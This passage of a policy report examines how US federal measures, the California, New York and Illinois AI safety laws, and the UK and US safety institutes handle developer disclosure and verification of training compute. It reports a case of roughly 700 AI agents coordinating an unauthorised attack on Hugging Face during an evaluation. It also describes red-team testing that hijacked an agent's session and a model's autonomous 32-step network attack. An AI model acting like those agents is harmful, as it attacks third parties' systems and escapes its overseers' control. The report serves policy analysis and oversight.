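The revocation did not change the act, so a president could order a new survey without new legislation, and the next president could cancel it just as easily. The act's information powers would have to be in force when the survey was ordered, and Congress has to renew them periodically.

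### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration later took more interest in advanced models but relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had specified 90 days. The framework for this access was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release it. Access to a finished model is different from information about how the developer trained it.

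On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Who receives the results |
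|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into systems | The company |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three and see that problems are fixed | The board itself |

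None of these commitments concerns training data, training compute or scaling. They mention training only as a period when the company should monitor its model. The findings go to the company's own directors, so the last column does not list the government.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are complex. This is a fair point about a model's behaviour, which even its developer may not fully understand, but it is much less convincing for training compute, because an official can compare a job log with a cloud bill without knowing how the model works.

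The signatories acknowledge in the accord that the measures may eventually belong in law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some dates with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

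| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce the technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

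Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive its first audit report a year later. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates do not extend the accord to compute or scaling, but auditors may come across information about both. To find out whether a company monitored a model during training, an auditor would want to know when the company tested it and how far training had progressed at each test. The job log and saved checkpoints would show this. An auditor could become the first outsider to examine a developer's primary records of a large run.

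Under the 2026 accord, the company hires the auditor, and neither has to send the government a report. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so one company could require its engineers to keep training logs for years while another did not mention logs. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make their internal standards more similar.

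### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not filled the gap. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that congressional committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identify three serious proposals on advanced AI as of 4 December. These proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

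| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would evaluate models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Most likely source of training information | Evaluation | The application for approval | Evaluators on site, and limits on development |

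The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, led by Republican Jay Obernolte. That version would have required large developers to provide model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would write all of these about themselves, except the audits. The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

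The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives a regulator leverage, because an applicant that wants to sell its model has a strong reason to supply missing records quickly. The regulator has less leverage before release, when a developer may already be using the model internally.

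**The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would have government evaluators test models before developers use them, even internally. Evaluators who work inside a company are also well placed to learn which training records exist, but testing a model does not by itself entitle them to read the job log.

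Of the three, the draft comes closest to regulating scaling. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US safety institute, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include training compute. CAISI would have to measure compute to enforce a limit on it, so developers would have to provide figures and officials would have good reason to check them.

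The measurement would have to be better than the EU's. Suppose CAISI barred a developer from using more than three times the compute of its previous largest run, and the developer reported exactly three times as much. If both figures could be wrong by 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6. Using the same method for both runs would narrow that range considerably, because most of the errors would cancel out. A limit on growth therefore needs a consistent method more than a perfectly accurate one.

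A limit on the growth of capabilities would be harder to check. Officials would need a measure that stayed meaningful from one model to the next, and developers would have an incentive to make their models score badly on it.

Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, Duball reported, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. For now, the binding duties on US developers come from state law.

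## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover. Covered developers must produce documents about the risks of the finished model and how the company manages them, but none of the three laws requires them to disclose their compute figures, training records or scaling results.

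### What California developers disclose

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

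| Document | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million ("large" developers) | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All covered developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
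| Incident report | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services |

The framework describes how a large developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased parameters against theft. None of the ten is training compute, data or scaling. A developer that uses growth in compute to decide when to test a model would probably explain this in the framework, but it could just as well choose a rule that doesn't involve compute.

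The transparency report is the document most closely tied to an individual training run. Suppose a large developer trains a model on 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days at 40% utilisation, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The table shows the minimum the developer could publish about that model and still comply.

| Question about the model | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| When did it come out, and what is it for? | The release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use |
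| What can it produce? | Its languages and types of output |
| Could it contribute to a catastrophe? | Summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results |
| Did anyone else test it? | The extent to which outside evaluators took part |
| How much compute did training use? | Nothing |
| How many chips did it run on, and for how long? | Nothing |
| How many parameters and training tokens does it have? | Nothing |
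| What loss did it reach, and what had the developer forecast? | Nothing |

A covered developer with lower revenue can leave out the risk summaries and the part about outside evaluators, so its report could fit on half a page.

Developers may publish this information within a longer document, such as the system card that many already issue with a new model. The Legislature encourages them to disclose more than the minimum. Readers cannot conclude from a system card that a model passed 10^26 operations, because developers also issue system cards for smaller models.

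The state may learn things the public doesn't know from the summaries filed with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including models it never releases. For example, if a developer assesses the catastrophic risk of a large parent model that it uses only for distillation, it sends the state a summary of the assessment. The summary might reveal that the model exists, although the developer doesn't have to give its size. Developers file both these summaries and incident reports through a confidential portal listed on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

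An incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to attach logs of the incident or the training run.

### Who checks the threshold?

A California developer determines for itself whether SB 53 applies. It doesn't have to register or notify anyone when a training run passes 10^26 operations. If it calculates 9 × 10^25, it files nothing, so the state has no figure to question. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to keep a record of its compute figure, whereas EU law normally does.

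A lawsuit could still reveal the compute figure. To penalise a company for failing to publish a report on a model, the Attorney General would have to show that the model was above the threshold. If the company denied this, the state could demand its job logs and run plan as relevant evidence. SB 53 can therefore give officials access to primary records, but only if they already have good reason to suspect a violation.

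### What gives the summaries weight

**False statements.** A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute figure would not break either rule by itself, but it might if the company used it to argue that a model was too small to be dangerous.

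**Penalties.** Under SB 53, large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue roughly 300 times as much. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for smaller covered developers, although they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The penalty also applies when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This is probably the strongest provision in the law because it makes a company's published promises legally binding, though it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

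**Redaction.** Developers can remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers only redacted information. If a developer never put a compute figure in the document, readers will see no redaction, and the developer can delete the job log behind the figure without violating this rule.

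**Whistleblowers.** California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

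An engineer who manages a training cluster probably doesn't fall into this group, even though they may be the person who knows that a run took 1.4 × 10^26 operations rather than 9 × 10^25. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed protection for contractors entirely. "Illusion" is too strong for the engineer's case, because California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53, although it doesn't give them access to the new anonymous channel.

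### Why California chose published summaries

California nearly adopted a much more demanding law. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes what SB 1047 would have required.

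| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols, including the ability to shut the model down | Nothing specific to the run |
| Outside check | Third-party auditor | None |
| Unredacted documents | The Attorney General could request them | The developer keeps them |
| Computing clusters | Operators assess whether a customer intends to train a covered model | No duty |
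| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat offences, for certain harms | $1 million per violation |

Two of these provisions would have helped officials check how much compute a training run used. Cluster operators would have collected information about large runs independently of developers, and the state would have needed to know the cost of a run's compute to set the penalty. For a run that cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million.

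Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

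The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency to gather that evidence. It compared AI developers with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. If AI developers had to disclose their risk assessments, policymakers could act on what the companies knew. The comparison supports a stronger law than California passed, because the public learned much of what it knows about tobacco companies from internal documents that surfaced in lawsuits and leaks rather than from summaries the companies wrote.

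Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the group's recommendations. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the bill as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach. By September, amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns had removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the public's right to see risk assessments for internal use. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

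SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, despite Newsom's complaint about regulating by size. The threshold is easier to defend in this law because misclassifying a model does less damage when the consequence is a short report than when it is a shutdown plan and an audit. The committee's analysis suggests that legislators had not looked closely at the number, though. It describes 10^26 FLOP as operations per second, a speed that would require about 100 billion H100s, whereas the law correctly uses the total number of operations.

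Critics see the choice as a retreat. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the Legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor, requiring a company only to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

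*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), offers the fullest defence of SB 53. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which rules will work, but that waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed. On their account, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own practices and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Some of the writers have a stake in the approach. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

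The argument for starting with disclosure is reasonable, particularly for a state with few specialists, but it is weaker on verification. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to request a record or send an inspector, and the audit that would have provided some verification was dropped. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Training records would be useful evidence of such automation, since faster progress might appear in them before a developer released anything.

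### New York: a law that officials could extend

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act would also have given the state's Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final text does not.

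New York's law has two requirements that California's lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the registration to include the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but not a list of models or their training compute. The office will publish the names of registered companies, so outsiders will know which companies consider themselves covered, but not which model took a company over the threshold or by how much.

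One of the contacts must be responsible for receiving the office's inquiries, but the act doesn't expressly require the company to answer them or give the office a power to demand records. The office has a better chance of getting information through its power to make rules, which lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The registration form must also contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could try to add a field for training compute without new legislation.

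A developer might object that the act's examples, such as follow-up information on incidents and copies of safety frameworks, have little to do with training. The office could reply that the list is expressly not exhaustive, and that it needs to know which models exceed 10^26 operations to tell whether a company has reported on all its covered models. That seems a sound reason to request a single compute figure, but a weaker one to request loss curves or scaling experiments, which don't affect whether the law applies.

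The act also makes large developers pay the office's running costs, so the office could afford to hire people who understand the developers' answers. The act has no whistleblower protections.

### Illinois: what the auditor must see

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

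Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit covers the duties in one section of the act: the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries for internal use, and the rules on false statements and redaction. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the required compliance audit doesn't cover it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls.

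The act does not mention training records, so whether an auditor can see them depends on what is "reasonably necessary". Auditors should be able to see them in at least two situations.

An auditor has to check that the developer published a transparency report for every covered model. Suppose a company released five models and published reports on three, explaining that the other two were below the threshold because they took 8 × 10^25 operations each. The auditor cannot confirm that no report is missing without knowing how the company calculated those figures, and a careful auditor would ask for the job logs. Later training counts towards the total, so the logs would have to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

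An auditor might also need training records to check whether a developer has followed its own framework. If a company promises to test for dangerous capabilities each time training compute has grown fourfold, the auditor needs to know how much compute had been used at each test. The auditor would have little reason to ask for those figures if the company promised only to test "at appropriate intervals".

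Loss curves and small test runs would rarely count as necessary, though an auditor might need them if the developer had relied on a scaling forecast to skip an evaluation.

Most of what the auditor sees will stay with the developer. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which protects its secrets but prevents anyone else from checking the auditor's work later. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The report has to describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, so an official who wants to know whether anyone independent has looked at a training log can start there.

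The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. These conditions partly answer an objection from John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who said of an earlier draft that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI reported that the industry group TechNet was still concerned after the amendments that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety. Compute is one of the less subjective things they could examine.

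| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027, framework and audits in 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
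| Way to add a compute figure without a new law | None | By rule, and perhaps through the registration form | Perhaps through the registration form |

The substantial difference between the Illinois law and California's SB 53 is the audits. The two laws have nearly the same provision for an anonymous reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an improvement.

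### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no penalty appears to have followed. An outsider who makes such a claim has to assume that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because SB 53's framework duties apply only to models above that threshold.

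A more serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, Mission Local, 2026). At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

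Snow's reading follows from the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack generally counts only if it does harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that 700 agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack showed such a risk. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

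California has since used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a formal investigation into the attack. He wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

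In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit lets the state demand documents relevant to its claims. These could include training records if how OpenAI trained the agents helps explain what they did. California may therefore obtain more primary evidence from this case than from a year of routine filings under SB 53.

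### Attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on courts accepting the government's arguments or states yielding to protect their funding. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law seven months later, which suggests the threat has had limited effect. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its earlier gridlock on data protection, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

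SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data sets. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and argued that it violated the company's right to free speech. The American Bazaar reported that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

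A developer could make similar arguments against a state rule on training compute. The trade-secret argument would be fairly weak against a rule requiring a single rounded figure, since competitors can often estimate it already, and weaker still if the figure went confidentially to a regulator. It would be much stronger against a rule requiring developers to publish the results of scaling experiments.

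## What the UK and US safety institutes are given

No law requires a developer to give anything to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or to its American counterpart, CAISI. Developers still let both institutes test unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, which is more access than any of the three state laws requires. The institutes use this access to find out what a model can do. Public accounts of their tests contain almost nothing about how the developers trained the models.

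### The legal footing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want that legislation. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety. Two other gaps on its list are closer to training records: developers' safety claims are not independently verified, and controls on training and internal use are insufficient.

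On 19 October, the UK government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that might fill part of the first gap. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer might fall under the law as a critical supplier simply because an energy company used its model.

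The two readings are compatible, because the secondary legislation will decide how far the power goes. Even on the broad reading, a cyber security law is a weak basis for requesting a loss curve, though it might support a request for a job log if an incident happened during training. The bill had still not passed on 30 November, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had told the committee in September that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

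The United States has no duty of this kind either. The executive order of June 2026 only encouraged developers to give the government access to models before release. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any request for training information. The accord that six companies signed later that month does not oblige anyone to give CAISI access.

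The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position on paper, since it can order an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses.

### What the agreements promise

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and several governments made legally non-binding commitments to cooperate on testing advanced models before and after release. AISI grew out of these commitments, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Later agreements are each between one government and one company.

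| Date | Parties | Main terms known to the public | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | Apparently not |
| February 2025 | UK government and Anthropic | Use of Claude in public services; responsible deployment | Yes |
| December 2025 | UK government and Google DeepMind | Priority access to scientific models; enhanced technical information for AISI | Yes |
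| December 2025 | AISI and Google DeepMind | Shared data and ideas; joint publications | Apparently not |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests before and after release; models with reduced or no safeguards | Apparently not |

AISI also has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The texts of these agreements do not appear to be public. The published memorandum with Anthropic is mostly about public services rather than model evaluations. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes a plan to explore how the company's assistant could help people use them.

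CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CIO Dive reports that the updated terms include directives from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan. The August 2024 announcement is therefore an unreliable guide to the two companies' current obligations to CAISI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* states that the three companies that joined in 2026 "may" supply models with reduced safeguards, which leaves the choice to them.

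Of all these terms, the promise of "technical information" in the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* comes closest to covering training records. The phrase could include a compute figure or the results of small test runs, but a description of a safeguard would also qualify. An official could cite the phrase when asking for the compute figure but could not use it to compel disclosure, because the memorandum is not legally binding, as Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* notes.

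The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says that the research agreement of the same month includes "shared access to data and ideas". The partners plan to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds AI's social and emotional effects on users. Researchers can study all of these without training-run data such as loss curves, so the shared data may not include it.

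### What testers receive

The most detailed public information concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Security Institute says both provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon also lists documentation among what they provided. Each company published a more specific account in September 2025.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its systems for blocking misuse and versions of its models without certain safeguards. It also let testers read the reasoning traces of its safety monitors, the written steps those programs generate to classify whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic provided several configurations of its protective filters, from none to the full set, and the filters' scores for each request.

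Testers learn much more when they can also test a model with its safeguards removed. If the ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they cannot tell whether it could have done the work. They can measure its ability using a version that does not refuse, then use the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards contain that ability. Reasoning traces also help, because testers can see why a filter let a request through and design the next attack accordingly.

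Three exercises give an idea of how the work proceeds.

The UK and US institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report in November 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute set its own tasks and compared the results with those of earlier models. The US institute tested the safeguards with publicly known attack methods, most of which worked.

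**Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025.** CyberScoop reported that the companies had been working with the two institutes for about a year, and that the researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. These vulnerabilities, combined with a method for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, reporting what it found and attacking the repaired version.

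In April 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a well-protected company.

| Exercise | Length of access | Training compute and loss | Scaling results |
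|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Limited", with no number of days | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards, 2025 | Roughly a year, in several rounds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Claude Mythos | Not stated | Not mentioned | None from Anthropic, but AISI made its own |

The published accounts contain no sign that developers shared training figures, and none of the three exercises depended on them. Developers may have shared such figures in confidence, and an institute that received them would probably not say so.

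The entry in the last cell refers to compute used to run the model. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that it got further with a larger budget. Testers can produce this kind of scaling curve without the developer's records because they control the token budget, but they can't do the same for training compute because training ended before their tests began.

AISI has also measured progress over time. Narayan told Parliament that, in tests AISI published in May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is growth by a factor of about 5.3 a year. Most of the newest models were well above the trend. This is a good independent measurement by a public body, and it required only access to the models.

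### What a finished model reveals about its training

Many different histories could produce the same test score. Suppose a developer's new model completes tasks five times as long as its predecessor could. The developer might have used ten times the pre-training compute, the same compute with better data, or much more reinforcement learning. The new model might also reason for longer before it acts. Testers can test this last explanation by giving both models the same token budget. If the gap remains, training must account for it, but testers cannot tell from the scores which part of training did.

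Testers can still recover some facts about a training run from the model itself:

- They can ask about events month by month and see where the model's knowledge stops, which gives a rough date for the end of its training data.
- They can check whether it completes passages from a particular book or test word for word. If it does, the text was very probably in the training data. A failure proves little, because models forget most of what they train on.
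- With access to the parameters, they can count them.
- With access to the probability the model gives each token, they can calculate its loss on a text of their own choosing.

The last of these is the most useful for questions about scaling. Loss is usually the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

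For example, if a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the sum of the logarithms is about −4.61 and the loss is about 1.15. An institute with a large private collection of text could measure every new model on it and compare developers fairly, without relying on one developer's test set. Neither institute appears to have published such a measurement.

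The first obstacle is that fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, so the loss of a finished assistant is not the loss its developer recorded in pre-training. The institute would need the model from before fine-tuning, and public accounts do not show that developers provide it. The second obstacle is that one model gives only one point on the scaling curve, and the developer has the small models that supply the rest.

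Training compute is even harder to infer from tests. Tests could distinguish a leading model from one trained with a hundredth of the compute, but not a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, although only the second would fall under the Californian law. Knowing the parameter count would not be enough to calculate compute, because the number of training tokens would still be unknown.

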